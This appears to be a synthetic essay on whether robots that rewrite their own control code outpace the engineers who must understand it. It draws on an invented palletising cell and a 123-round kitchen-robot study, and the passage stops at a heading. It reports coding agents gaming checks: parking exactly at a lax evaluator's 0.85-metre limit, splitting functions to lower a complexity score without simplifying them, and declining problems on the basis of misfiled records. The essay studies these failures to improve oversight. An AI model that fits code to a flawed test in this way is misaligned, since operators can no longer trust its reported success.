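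The team also published a version for readers, with explanations and a guide to its structure. It is about 300,000 lines long, four times the length of the compact version, so line count is a poor measure of legibility. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, checked the compact version and has been writing up the ideas behind the proof. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes his second draft, which is 265 pages long and still incomplete. In December, International Business Times Australia reported that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard had said no human yet fully understood the proof.

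The rewriting gives reason for optimism about the fourth ability, changing one thing without disturbing others. Sernau's team could replace whole sections because the checkers would reject any version that no longer proved the theorem. People can safely change a program before they understand it if an automatic check covers everything that must stay the same.

A picking routine rarely has a check that complete. Engineers can prove some properties of control code, but whether the arm drops a box depends on cardboard, hoses and suction cups, which no proof checker can inspect. A correct proof also stays correct, so nobody has to explain a sudden failure like the box that fell at ten past three.

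### Code that technicians have patched for years

People wrote control programs that nobody could explain long before AI agents did. *Evolution of Software in Automated Production Systems* (Vogel-Heuser, Fay and colleagues, 2015) surveys how factory software changes after delivery. Plants stay in service for decades, and their mechanical parts, electronics and software change at different rates. Technicians make some software changes on site, under pressure to restart production, and the documentation often falls behind.

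In the palletising cell, one such change might leave the start signal looking like this:

```
StartPick := BoxAtStop AND PalletInPlace AND RobotReady AND Timer7.Q;
```

The last condition becomes true three tenths of a second after a box reaches the stop. An engineer can see that at a glance, predict the delay, and explain why a pick started late, but can't tell why a technician wanted the delay. Boxes may have bounced off the end stop, or the timer may have compensated for a flickering sensor that was replaced years ago. Deleting the timer might save three tenths of a second per box, or it might bring back a fault that nobody on site remembers.

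An engineer can experiment with one unexplained timer, but when there are sixty, the sensible course is to leave the old lines alone and add new ones below them, which makes the program even harder to change. Such a machine may run well for years because the people around it have learned to predict its behavior by watching it, even though they have lost much of their ability to change it.

It is fairer to compare an agent's code with a program of this kind than with a textbook example. An agent that writes down the purpose of each edit could leave a better record than a hurried technician does. But the plant can sometimes call the technician, who may remember the bouncing boxes, while it has no one to ask about an agent's edits if the agent's reasons were never saved.

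### Turing, Wiener and Samuel

The idea of directing a machine without understanding its workings is about as old as the idea of teaching one. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed building a simple "child" machine and educating it. He expected its teacher to be largely ignorant of its inner workings but still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. Thompson was later in much the same position as this teacher with his circuit. In ordinary computing, by contrast, Turing saw the programmer as trying to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. He treated the teacher's ignorance as a normal feature of learning machines and did not present it as a danger.

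Turing also considered how a machine's rules could change if they are supposed to describe everything it will ever do. He answered that learning changes only lesser, temporary rules, while the underlying ones stay fixed. The palletising cell works this way. The agent can rewrite the picking routine any number of times, but the robot controller still interprets each instruction as it did before. An engineer who knows the fixed rules can read any version of the routine, given enough time.

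Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that learning machines might develop strategies "at rates that baffle their programmers". He was willing to grant that people can in principle eventually understand any machine they build. But if understanding takes longer than the machine takes to act, he argued, criticism comes too late to be useful. He compared this to a driver who reacts only after the car has hit the wall.

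One of Wiener's examples was a draughts program that had learned to beat its author, Arthur Samuel of IBM. Samuel replied in *Science* the same year with an article he labelled a refutation. He argued that a machine has no will and that nothing comes out of it that people have not put in. In his view, this holds even for a program that modifies its own rules, or its rules for modifying rules, because somebody must first have told it how to proceed.

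Thompson's circuit supports Samuel's argument about where a machine's behaviour comes from. Thompson chose the chip, the scoring rule and the breeding program that produced every bit in the circuit, with chance supplying the variations. He still could not explain the circuit, so tracing behaviour back to human instructions is not the same as understanding it. Samuel's argument also does not answer Wiener's point about time. If the palletising agent installs a new picking routine at ten in the morning and the engineer finishes studying it at four in the afternoon, the engineer then understands the routine, but at one box every five seconds the arm has already moved more than 4,000 boxes with it.

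## The argument that self-rewritten code outruns its operators

Wiener's point about time is one step in a longer argument against letting machines rewrite their own control code:

1. Changes arrive faster than people can study them.
2. The agent keeps each change for its performance, not its clarity.
3. Changes accumulate and interact.
4. Operators who do not understand the code cannot foresee or correct dangerous behaviour.

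Therefore, allowing self-modification makes the machine less safe to run.

Software researchers have evidence on most of this. The weakest step is the one about people.

### Changes arrive faster than people can study them

The figures in this example are invented. The palletising cell's agent puts 20 changes of 60 lines each into use every day, for a total of 1,200 lines. The controls engineer reads 300 lines an hour for two hours a day, or 600 lines. After 30 days, 18,000 lines are unread, and an engineer who reads in order has only reached the changes from day 15. The newest change will be read 30 days later, and by then the agent will have made 600 more changes.

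If the agent writes *a* lines a day and the engineer reads *r*, the newest change after *t* days waits (*a*/*r* − 1) × *t* days to be read. With these figures *a*/*r* is 2, so the wait grows by a day every day. If the agent wrote 10 per cent more than the engineer could read, the wait after 30 days would be three days, and if it wrote 10 per cent less, there would be no backlog. The premise therefore depends on *a*/*r*, which the plant can change.

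Halving each change to 30 lines would make the two rates equal, but only if a 30-line change takes half as long to study as a 60-line one. Suppose the engineer needs three minutes per change to find out which other routines call the edited one. Twenty changes then use up an hour, and the remaining hour covers 300 lines, so each change could be no longer than 15 lines.

Reviewing changes in weekly batches saves reading only when the agent rewrites its own recent work. Suppose it replaces two-thirds of a week's 8,400 lines within the week. The engineer can read the remaining 2,800 lines in under five days, so the backlog stops growing. But a change from the start of the week may run for nearly twelve days before the engineer reads it, and nobody reads the versions that ran for a day before the agent replaced them.

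A cap of ten changes a day also keeps the machine from writing code faster than the engineer can read it, but it slows improvement. The cap works best from the first day. If the plant waits a month and then imposes a cap of eight, the engineer can read 120 more lines a day than the machine writes and needs 150 days to clear the backlog. The plant could go further and add a gate, a test or approval that each change must pass before it goes into use. If the gate requires the engineer to read each change, no unread code runs. But then a person decides what goes into use, so the machine no longer modifies itself.

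Coding agents can write much more code than the engineer in this example could handle. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Turing Machines*, had agents write all the code for a simulated two-armed robot that hangs up mugs, makes toast and sweeps blocks. The code came to about 66,000 lines, which would take 110 days to read at 600 lines a day. A steady reading speed is also unrealistic. According to *Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026), studies of people who review agents' code frequently find cognitive overload, or "verification fatigue", when there are many changes. The engineer may therefore review code less well as the backlog grows.

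The strongest objection to the first premise is that AI can also explain code. The engineer only has to cover twice as many lines an hour to keep up, and Siemens' anecdote about new engineers learning a project in days instead of weeks suggests a larger gain. But the engineer then depends on the explanations being right, so their reliability needs testing too. Even with twenty accurate summaries a day, the engineer might not know what the changes do in combination.

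### The agent keeps each change for its performance, not its clarity

The tests, evaluators, memory and instructions that surround a coding agent make up its harness, which determines which changes the agent keeps. Hu and colleagues use a simple rule. They count how often the robot succeeds at a task on a fixed set of trial layouts, and accept a change to the code θ only if

J(θ + change) ≥ J(θ) + ε

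where J is the number of successes and ε is a margin for luck. They set the margin at four successes, because repeated runs of the same program differ by one to three. They also require that other tasks get no worse.

The rule for choosing which version of the code to keep does not include clarity. Suppose the palletising agent has two versions of `PickBox` that never drop a box. One is five lines long and takes 5 seconds. The other has a separate approach for each box size, is sixty lines long and takes 4.9 seconds. If the harness compares only drops and speed, it keeps the sixty-line version.

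Clear structure can nevertheless improve performance. In *RESET*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a person demonstrates a task once, software reconstructs the scene in simulation, and a coding agent practises there. The agent writes the program as a graph of steps, each with checks on entry and exit, so a failed run leaves a record of which step failed and why. On two tasks, the agent went from no successes to 100 and 98 per cent within five rounds of revision. When the researchers withheld the record and reported only success or failure, it reached 12 per cent on one task and stayed at zero on the other after eight rounds. The structure that makes faults traceable thus also helped the agent repair them. These results do not show whether a technician would find the records as useful.

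A plant can also tell the agent to write simple code. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such instructions work over time. It gave agents 36 programming problems whose requirements grew in stages, and at each stage the agent had to extend its own earlier code without seeing the tests. One problem starts with a search tool for Python files and later adds other languages, so an agent that builds Python into everything at the start makes its code harder to extend later.

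The researchers measured what they call structural erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions with more than ten independent paths through them. A function's complexity is its number of paths multiplied by the square root of its length in lines. Erosion rose over the stages in 77 per cent of runs. Agents instructed to write good code started with better code, but it then deteriorated at the same rate. The instructions also raised costs by an average of 12.1 per cent and lowered correctness by 2.3 percentage points.

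Frequent measurement works much better than a general instruction. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) gave four newer models a short report after every turn in which they changed code, naming each changed function with more than six paths. A comparison group received the same message without the measurements. On problems from Orlanski and colleagues' benchmark, erosion ended below 1 per cent for all four models with the reports, compared with 5 to 70 per cent in the comparison group. They detected no effect on correctness, although in one analysis they found signs of a small drop when they combined these reports with others about gaps in testing.

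But an agent can lower this score without making the program simpler. Suppose `PickBox` has 36 lines and eleven yes-or-no decisions, which give it twelve paths. Its complexity is 12 × √36 = 72. Four simpler routines, with three paths and 16 lines each, have a combined complexity of 48, so erosion is 72/120, or 60 per cent. If the agent splits `PickBox` into three functions with four or five paths each, erosion falls to zero, although the arm still makes the same decisions.

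Chapados and colleagues checked for this by merging functions that had only one caller back into that caller. For three of the models, only 8 to 18 per cent of the improvement on these problems remained. The code did become somewhat simpler, since the total number of branches fell by 14 to 21 per cent. Shorter functions may help a technician who needs to read one of them, but they are less help to an engineer who has to know how all the special cases combine.

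An agent can document its code with little effort, and a comment on why `Timer7` exists would have spared the engineer much guesswork. Documentation also adds to the reading, as it did with the Riemann proof. Even so, these replies weaken the argument. A plant that rewards performance alone chose to do so when it set up the harness, and it can choose differently.

### Changes accumulate and interact

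The idea that software decays as people change it goes back to Meir Lehman, who studied programming at IBM in 1969. He based his first "laws of software evolution" on a single product, the OS/360 operating system. *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution* (Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2013) traces how he revised them. In the 1978 wording of the second law, a large program's structure deteriorates and its complexity grows as it is continuously changed, unless somebody works to maintain or reduce that complexity.

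Lehman later restricted his laws to programs that serve some activity in the real world, because the world keeps changing and the program has to change with it. The picking routine is one of these programs, since suppliers change their cardboard. A program that only has to meet a fixed specification is finished once it is correct.

The second law has not held up well. Herraiz and colleagues list nine sets of findings on open-source software, and only one, a qualitative review of eight projects, fully confirms it. Several of the others tested the law only indirectly, by measuring size. If complexity made each change harder, growth should have slowed, and often it did not. Commercial software may behave differently. A 1988 thesis described by Herraiz and colleagues found that software followed Lehman's laws once a company had marketed it, but that software from research and academic groups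 did not.

Whether programs follow Lehman's law depends largely on how researchers measure complexity, which he never specified. In *Towards a better understanding of software evolution*, Neamtiu, Xie and Chen (2011) examined 705 releases of nine long-lived programs. The total number of paths through the code rose in all nine, but the number relative to program size rose in only three. The law's "unless" clause could account for the other six if programmers had deliberately kept complexity down. But Neamtiu and colleagues had found in earlier work that programmers rarely try to, and that complexity falls mostly as a by-product of larger restructuring.

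A program's total complexity matters more to the argument about operators than Lehman's critics might suggest. When a program doubles in size, a controls engineer who must know all of it has more to learn, even if the average function is no harder to read, though a technician looking for one fault may hardly notice the difference. The third premise can therefore hold even if the strict form of Lehman's law fails, but it is then mostly a claim about program growth.

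Agents may erode code faster than people do. Orlanski and colleagues compared their agents' code with 473 open-source Python projects and found that it was twice as eroded and that its erosion grew five times as fast per stage. However, the agents started from an empty folder, and a stage that adds a major feature is hard to compare with an ordinary update to a mature project.

In another of Chapados and colleagues' tests, agents updated established projects to their next release. Average erosion started at 33 per cent and, even without complexity reports, changed by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The palletising cell is more like these projects, because an integrator designed its structure, but one release is a short trial. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan for a longer one, with no results yet. Agents will redo fixes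 that programmers made before 2021, and the researchers will compare how maintenance problems build up over successive releases. Researchers have also measured growth directly in a robot that went through 123 rounds of rewriting.

Accumulation is less of a problem if new code doesn't change old behaviour. Hu and colleagues have their agents add options to shared functions, with each option off by default. When one task required lifting an object diagonally, away from the wall of a basket, the agent added a lift direction to the shared grasping function. Tasks that don't set it still lift straight up. After the agents had added new tasks, the success rate on older tasks whose own code hadn't changed was 79.9 per cent, compared with 78.4 per cent before. The comparison could have detected an overall shift of about four points.

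In the palletising cell, a gentler lift for thin cardboard could be an option that the jam-clearing routine never turns on, so the engineer would not need to recheck jam clearing. This answers the premise, but only for additions. A correction to the shared part of `PickBox` would still change jam clearing, and if forty options were turned on at once, the engineer would still have all their combinations to check.

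### Readable programs in place of network weights

Hu and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both present their robot programs as a "white box", in contrast to the neural networks that drive many research robots. When Hu and colleagues' robot dropped bowls that it held by the rim, one new line of code fixed the problem by limiting its carrying speed. A neural network would have needed more training, and no single line would have shown what had changed. Hu and colleagues' readable code also performed well, succeeding in 70 per cent of trials across 42 simulated tasks, compared with 31 per cent for the best competing system.

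The layout of the code also reduces how much an engineer must read to understand one task. About 14,000 of the 66,000 lines handle vision, movement and grasping for every task, and the 40 task programs average just under 600 lines each. An engineer who reads 600 lines a day could learn the shared code in about 23 days and a typical task program in one more, but would also need to read the code for that task's objects.

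Readable code is a strong reason for a plant to prefer an agent that edits routines over one that retrains a network. It is a much weaker answer to the argument against self-modification, because the palletising cell already had readable code before the agent arrived. The code in Hu and colleagues' project was also open to inspection, but coding agents read it and found and fixed the faults without people, so the project is not evidence that an engineer could have kept up.

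Both teams freeze the program before the robot uses it. Sun and colleagues ran frozen programs on four real robots, which succeeded in 223 of 280 trials. Freezing the program may matter more to operators than making its code readable, because it gives them time to study the program and what they learn stays true. They lose that advantage if an agent edits the picking routine twenty times a day, however readable each version is.

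Readable code can also mislead people about the machine as a whole. For one of Sun and colleagues' robots, a humanoid, the success rate on the same four tasks fell from 84 per cent in simulation to 33 per cent in reality. Its balance controller shifted the body whenever the arms moved, and the program did not compensate. A reader of the program could not have foreseen this without knowing about the balance controller, much as the engineer who reads only the PLC code misses the early "box clear" signal.

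### What operators have to understand

Taken literally, the fourth premise implies that nearly every factory is unacceptable, because no one at an ordinary plant understands all of its software. For example, few of the people who work beside a robot arm every day have ever studied the robot maker's path planner.

Operators can tolerate this ignorance partly because the software they haven't read stays the same. People can learn to predict a machine by watching it, as they do with code that technicians have patched for years, but only while its behavior stays the same. A robot that rewrites its own code can make that knowledge out of date overnight. The objection that operators never needed full understanding therefore partly supports the argument it is meant to answer, because frequent changes remove the familiarity they relied on instead.

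People can also get by with understanding a small part of a system, if it is the right part. Sun and colleagues asked a person to confirm the definition of success once for each of their eight tasks. Seven of the definitions needed no change. The eighth task was to place a carton upright on a box. When the criterion required only that the carton be on the box, a program that knocked it flat scored 100 per cent. Someone who knows what the task is for can catch that mistake by reading one condition, without reading the program.

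A forklift driver also needs to know that the arm will stop when someone walks through the light curtain, but doesn't have to read the picking routine to know this. If fixed limits hold no matter what code the agent writes, they can keep the machine's behaviour within bounds even when operators don't understand the code. This objection weakens the conclusion more than the others do, provided the limits cover every way the routine could hurt someone, including those a light curtain can't prevent, such as the arm throwing a box over the fence.

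"Cannot correct" is also too strong, because an operator can press the emergency stop without knowing why the arm is swinging too fast. Finding the cause and preventing it from recurring is harder, and on that point the fourth premise is right about the engineer who is 18,000 lines behind.

Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because the argument doesn't compare the risks the agent's changes add with the risks they remove. Suppose the changes cut dropped boxes from ten a day to two. Technicians then enter the robot's working area eight fewer times a day, and each entry is a risk. The agent may have made the cell safer overall while making its remaining faults harder to foresee. The premises support the narrower conclusion that the people responsible for the machine lose some of their ability to predict and repair the code the agent is allowed to edit. Whether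 this makes the machine less safe to run depends on how much harm that code can do and which hazards the changes remove, since some changes, such as one that only saves a tenth of a second per pick, remove none.

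## What 123 rounds of self-rewriting did to one robot's code

The claim that changes pile up and interact is hard to test because few machines have rewritten their own software for long. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026) describes a case at the National University of Singapore, where coding agents rewrote the software of a simulated kitchen robot in 123 rounds over several weeks. No person wrote any of the robot's code. Wang published a record of every round, including the changes that failed.

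### The robot and the rules

The robot was an arm on a wheeled base, with cameras on its head and wrist. Its main task was to take mustard and mayonnaise from the counter and put them on the top shelf of the fridge, after moving anything already there to another shelf. The task took about fifteen steps, and the robot couldn't see the condiments at the start. Wang later added two simpler tasks, moving an object from the counter to a cabinet or into the sink, and kept a fourth for testing only.

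The software had five parts that could change:

| Part | What it did | Who or what changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Task program | Called skills in order and stated what each step should achieve | An agent |
| Skills | Found objects and shelves, drove up to them, grasped objects | A second agent |
| Outside models | Outlined objects in images, suggested grasps, planned movements | A third agent |
| Routing rules | Chose between versions of a skill | Software that refitted them to logged results |
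| Harness | Judged each step, tested changes, stored past attempts, described the robot's motors | People only |

People could repair only the harness. All three agents used the same OpenAI model at any one time. It was GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning effort for the first 75 rounds, then GPT-6 Astra at low effort, raised to medium effort from round 85.

In each round the robot attempted every task, usually in four scenes. The evaluator, which had access to the simulator's internal state, judged every step and gave a short diagnosis of each failure. The skill-writing agent received these diagnoses, its own earlier attempts and camera images of the failed steps. It then had up to three tries at each problem.

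A changed skill had to pass several tests. The harness first replayed the recorded failure with the new code, then compared the old and new versions on fresh scenes and on the fourth task, which the agent never saw. Later in the experiment, Wang added tests on hidden recordings of failures and on other skills the change might affect. A change that passed went live in the next round without anyone approving the code, so this was self-modification, although only in a simulator.

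### What 57 accepted changes achieved

The agents made 847 attempts, and 57 skill changes passed the gates. The robot failed the fridge task in all 486 completed runs and the cabinet task in all 256. It succeeded at the sink task in 14 of 230 runs, but in nine of those an earlier step had gone wrong. Typically the gripper opened in the wrong place and the object happened to fall into the sink.

The agents' best work was a search skill. At first the robot's object finder picked out lookalikes of the target with high confidence, and the agent tried to rank the candidates better. People then corrected the evaluator so that it reported when no camera could see the target. The agent asked for a model that chooses where to look next, and received a planner with a bug that marked the robot's own starting position as occupied. The agent found the bug, requested a repair and wrote a skill for looking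 around.

By round 16, the robot was searching for things it could not see, using code that no person had written. Wang says that out-of-view failures then disappeared, but the round-by-round record lists many later ones, and one sink run in the last round failed for that reason.

Most of the accepted changes did little for the task as a whole, and simple arithmetic explains part of this. If a change raises the success rate of one step by Δp, the success rate of the whole task rises by

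(chance of reaching the step) × Δp × (chance of completing every later step)

During the rounds with all three tasks, 57 per cent of fridge runs failed at the first step and only 2.7 per cent got through the first four. If a better grasp raised the fifth step's success rate from 30 to 80 per cent, and the robot then completed the remaining steps half the time, the task's success rate would rise by 0.027 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.7 percentage points. At four fridge runs a round, that is one extra success every 37 rounds.

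In round 118, the gates accepted a new grasp that had beaten the old one on unseen scenes, but none of the next 60 runs of any task succeeded. The robot rarely reached the later steps of a task, so those steps gave the agent little evidence to learn from. Of the 57 accepted changes, 51 were to perception, which every task needs first.

Accepted changes can produce cumulative improvement under other conditions. *ReSkill* (2026) describes a system that tests each change as part of a complete task program before adopting it. Across ten tasks, its average success rate rose from 30.0 to 86.2 per cent on the scenes used for development. Even in this system, 24 of the last 26 failures in one task had passed the checks on single steps. An operator therefore can't assume from a log of accepted changes that the machine has improved.

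### How "the top shelf" became 33 thresholds

The robot most often failed the fridge task because it could not find the top shelf. Its models could not handle the meaning of a phrase, so the agent wrote code that imitated the meaning in the cases it had on record. Wang calls this response "semantic displacement".

The task program specified "the top shelf inside the fridge". One of the robot's image models, SAM 3, could outline every shelf but could not identify the top one. Another, Florence-2, could process the whole phrase but marked blurred areas across several shelves. Depth readings gave the distance to each surface, but they did not identify the top shelf either.

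The agent could edit the code that connected these models, so it wrote geometric rules there to handle recesses, hidden edges and thin neighbouring surfaces. Each rule had an adjustable threshold. When the robot failed again, the agent added another rule, and it never removed one in response to a failure. The skill for finding shelves grew to 3,056 lines with 33 thresholds, and it relied on an object finder of 5,032 lines with 48 more.

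The agent's rules suited particular views of the fridge. The harness had recorded two scenes for one version of the problem, and in each of 27 attempts the agent's code fixed the same scene and failed on the other. A fix in round 36 passed every gate and worked well until the task programs and camera angles changed. In the last 21 rounds, the robot picked the wrong region in every completed run of three of the four fridge scenes.

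An invented case from the palletising cell shows what such code is like to read. Suppose the cell must set crushed boxes aside, but its camera software measures only outlines and shadows. After a few weeks the agent's rule might be:

```
Crushed := (HeightLeft - HeightRight > 6)
           AND NOT (TapeWidth > 48)
           AND NOT (ShadowDepth < 11 AND BeltSpeed > 0.4);
```

An engineer can read the line and work out its result for any set of measurements. But the 6 came from one dented box, and the other numbers came from sound boxes that the first rule had wrongly rejected. Without pictures of those boxes, the engineer can't say why the limit is 6 millimetres or which boxes raising it to 8 would affect so, as with the technician's unexplained timer, they can't change it safely.

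Wang's two skills together had 8,088 lines and 81 thresholds. At 600 lines a day, the rate assumed earlier for the palletising engineer, reading every line once would take more than 13 days.

A different kind of model might have made most of those rules unnecessary. Wang showed four recorded views to Qwen2.5-VL, a fairly small model that interprets images and text together. It correctly located the top shelf and the one below in all four, taking about a second for each view. Four views are enough to show that the idea is feasible, but too few to show how reliable it would be. The agent was also a model of this general kind and had seen pictures of the failures, but it could pass on what it saw only by writing code.

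The agent kept asking for repairs to Florence-2 until a person suggested the other kind of model. The agent then installed several, but no skill ever called them. Of the 20 outside models that the agents registered, 12 never ran in a later task, so an engineer could not rely on the register to see which models the robot used. Using the new models would also have made the robot's choice of shelf harder to understand, because that choice would have moved from thousands of lines of code into weights that nobody can read.

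Code libraries do not have to grow this way. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey of skill libraries that change over time, reports that libraries with some pruning, merging or repair often do better than those that only grow. In one travel-planning system, switching off regular pruning and merging made the library 4.5 times larger and cut the success rate from 35.6 to 31.1 per cent. Pruning could have helped the robot and the people reading its code, but deleting rules would not have given the robot the missing information about which shelf was on top.

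### Parking at 0.85 metres

The agent also fitted its code to a mistake in the harness. Before a grasp, the evaluator had to check whether the robot had driven close enough to its target. For much of the experiment, it checked only whether the target was within 0.85 metres of the arm's base.

The agent's approach skill came to park the robot with the target almost exactly on the surface of that sphere. The evaluator recorded 276 successes at distances between 0.849 and 0.850 metres, but the robot could not reach the target in the grasps that followed. The description of the robot's motors left out a torso lift that could have brought the top shelf within reach. The agent reported 34 times that it lacked information about the motors.

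The approach skill used the figure 0.85 because the evaluator passed any position up to that distance. A technician who didn't know this would reasonably conclude that the code keeps the target just inside the arm's mechanical limit, since the arm is a Panda and its maker, Franka Emika (2018), gives its maximum reach as 855 millimetres. The technician might then raise the figure after fitting a longer arm, and the robot would again park too far away to grasp anything.

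Nothing in the approach skill would correct the technician's mistake, because the explanation was in the evaluator. People who want to know what an agent's code is for therefore need to see the version of the test that the code had to pass at the time. Barring the agent from editing the evaluator did not prevent the problem, because the agent only had to write code that scored well.

Agents also leave misleading limits in code for physical robots. *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a separate project led by a different Wang, had agents practise on a two-armed robot and then tested the finished programs. One agent set a reach limit of 0.49 metres with the gripper pointing straight down, although tilting the gripper by 15 degrees would have extended the reach to 0.56 metres. Its program failed in both test scenes that lay beyond the limit. Of 116 tests that failed wholly or partly, 87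 ended at a limit, rule or movement that an agent had chosen, usually after a single incident during practice. Someone reading such a program could easily mistake the agent's choice for a physical limit of the robot.

### Untried ideas recorded as failures

The records around the code were also unreliable. When the skill-writing agent thought that no code change could fix a problem, it could request research into a new model in either of two places. For much of the experiment, the harness treated requests in one of those places as robot code, tested them, and recorded them as failed attempts when the robot did not move.

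The harness did this to 88 attempts, 46 of which were about finding regions in the fridge. The agent later found its own requests in the history and assumed the problem was already being handled. It declined to work on the problem 15 times, once writing "I do not duplicate that request". The misfiled requests delayed work on the models that might have replaced the geometric rules.

This matters for auditability as well as performance. An investigator relying on the agent's memory would have read that the robot had tried better ways of finding shelves dozens of times without success, when nobody had tried them. Wang repaired the memory by giving each idea a status: tested and rejected, untestable, stopped by an infrastructure fault, pending, or never run. Only "tested and rejected" now counts against an idea.

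Other agents have inherited false beliefs too. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), agents learned by writing notes for themselves, and one agent wrote in its notes that it had to build towers by throwing blocks because placing them was unreliable. When the researchers deleted that belief from the notes, the agent built taller towers. In one simulated run in *SEAR*, an agent built a success checker from 16 attempts and saved the checker's verdict as fact. The checker later reported 699 successes, but 91 per cent of them were false. That run scored 4.6 per cent overall, while two others with the same set-up scored 15.5 and 23.6 per cent.

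### How much this says about legibility

Wang measured the robot's performance and the size of its code, but did not test whether engineers could understand the code. The shelf-finding skill is good evidence that an agent can produce long code full of unexplained numbers when the harness rewards fixing recorded failures. It does not show how much an engineer could have learned from that code in a day, or whether an engineer under the same pressure would have written clearer code.

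Wang's account also shows that people kept some understanding. With complete records, Wang could count the thresholds, trace the parking distance back to the evaluator and reconstruct why the agent had declined certain problems. The agent's reasons for declining to change a skill helped, because they often pointed to real faults in the harness. But Wang is an expert who did this over the course of a research project, while a technician with a stopped machine has only minutes.

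People made 113 repairs to the harness during the experiment, about two for every accepted change. Most concerned what the agents were told, what they remembered and what counted as a pass. Small changes in wording seemed to have large effects. After people added a paragraph warning against fixes that suit only one scene, the agent declined every problem for two rounds. They then added an explanation that the next attempt could build on a rejected one, and 11 of 12 attempts in round 96 were real edits. A plant with a similar system would need someone who understands the harness in detail, and that person might have less time to read the robot's code.

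Wang blames the harness more than the agent. The search skill is the strongest evidence for this, because the agent succeeded there once it had an accurate diagnosis, the means to fix the problem and a reliable test. Raising the agent's reasoning effort made no visible difference.

The choice of model may still have mattered more than Wang's account suggests, and a different one might have left the robot with better code under the same harness. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which Wang used for the first 75 rounds, on a demanding set of simulated tasks with and without libraries. It succeeded in 46.9 per cent of trials with no library, 42.4 per cent with one it had built itself, and 60.6 per cent with one that Claude Opus 5 had written. GPT-5.6 Sol's own library consisted mostly of recipes for locating objects, and the model kept adjusting old thresholds after they had failed on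 a new scene.

Wang's study cannot settle this, because it covers one run in one simulated kitchen, and the models and the harness changed during that run. In *SEAR*, two runs with the same model and set-up differed by 20.9 percentage points. Another run of Wang's experiment might therefore end with far fewer or far more than 33 thresholds and 3,056 lines.

### Measuring comprehension directly

Studies of ordinary programmers are a starting point for measuring what Wang did not. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 people write one short piece of code themselves and produce another with an AI chatbot. The researchers then planted faults in both pieces and in a third that the participants had never seen. Participants found 88.5 per cent of the faults in their own code, 80 per cent in the chatbot-assisted code and 66.9 per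 cent in the unfamiliar code, taking an average of 37, 60 and 109 seconds per fault found, respectively.

An engineer whose machine rewrites itself overnight is closest to the third case, having neither written the code nor asked for it. But that result is weak evidence about the effect of AI authorship, because any unfamiliar code takes effort. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of AI authorship from that of unfamiliarity. In its experiment with 151 participants, mostly professionals, developers new to the code extended programs that others had written with or without an AI assistant. There was no significant difference in how long the work took or in the quality of the result. The experiment took place in late 2024, before coding agents were common, and each program had gone through only one earlier round of changes.

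A study of self-rewritten robot code could combine the two designs. Researchers would save a robot's software after, say, 10, 40, 80 and 123 rounds and give it to controls engineers and technicians who had never seen it. They would also need two comparison programs with a similar success rate, one written by human engineers and one that an agent had shortened without changing its behaviour. Without these, researchers couldn't tell whether readers struggled because an agent had written the code or because it was so long.

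Each participant would have a realistic time limit, perhaps 20 minutes for a technician and four hours for an engineer, and would do one task for each of the four abilities that people need from a control program:

- Match the code on the robot to one of several stored versions.
- Predict which step will fail first in ten new scenes.
- Explain a recorded failure whose cause the researchers had planted.
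- Change one behaviour, such as the speed at which the arm approaches a shelf, after which the researchers would test everything else for side effects.

*STL* (2023) set a precedent for the prediction task by testing whether people could use a formal specification to judge if a robot's planned movement was valid. Predictions about Wang's robot would have to be probabilities, because its runs were not fully repeatable. Wang reran 36 comparisons in which the old and new versions of a skill had given different results, and the difference did not reappear in 16 of them. The researchers would also need a control group that watched recordings of the robot without reading any code, because someone who always guessed that the fridge task would fail at the first step would have been right 57 per cent of the time.

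Participants should state how confident they are in each answer, since an engineer who is wrong but certain is more likely to put a bad change on a machine. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on a test of how well people understood short logical conditions that AI models had written for Python code. Half the participants could also have an AI model explain the robot's code, which would test the objection that AI can restore the understanding people lose when it rewrites code.

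The study should cover at least three independent runs of the agent, given how much runs vary. It would also need more than 35 people, because Oertel and colleagues only just detected the difference between self-written and chatbot-assisted code, and this study would compare more versions.

If later versions were harder to predict and repair than other programs of the same length, that would support the argument that self-rewriting erodes understanding. If length explained the whole difference, regularly pruning the code would be the obvious remedy. If engineers with AI explanations did as well with the code from round 123 as with the code from round 10, the argument would be much weaker, at least for robots like this one.

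## Logging what changed and why

The project had kept a record of every round, so Wang could trace the kitchen robot's odd parking distance to a fault in the evaluator. A factory that lets an agent edit control code needs to record what the machine did, what code it was running at the time, and how that code came to be.

### Three records of one dropped box

Suppose the palletising arm drops a box. The machine record shows that the arm began to lift 0.4 seconds after the vacuum came on, when the suction had reached only 0.3 bar, half of what the routine requires for a firm grip. The code record shows that the controller was running version 418 of `PickBox`, which lifts after 0.4 seconds whether or not the grip is firm. The change record shows that the agent had added this time limit to shorten long waits, about an hour before the drop, and that the new version had passed 200 simulated picks.

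With all three records, an investigator can explain the drop and work out why the test missed the fault. The simulated boxes were rigid, so the suction cup always gripped them firmly within 0.4 seconds and the new time limit never took effect.

Without the machine record, the investigator knows that version 418 could have caused the drop but can't tell whether it did. The cardboard may have torn despite a firm grip, in which case version 417 would have dropped the box too.

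Without a record of which code was running, the plant can't tell whether the robot lifted early because of version 418 or because something in the controller failed while version 417 was running. It would need to correct the code in the first case and replace hardware in the second.

Without the change record, the investigator can still repair the routine but can't tell whether the agent or a technician wrote the time limit, what problem it was meant to solve, or which test it passed. The next version could therefore have the same fault and pass the same test.

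Investigators also need to match each pick to the code version that controlled it. The PLC and the robot controller each have their own clock. The arm picks a box every five seconds, so if one clock is a minute slow, an investigator could assign a dozen picks to the wrong version. Writing the version number into the log entry for each pick avoids this problem.

### A model log entry

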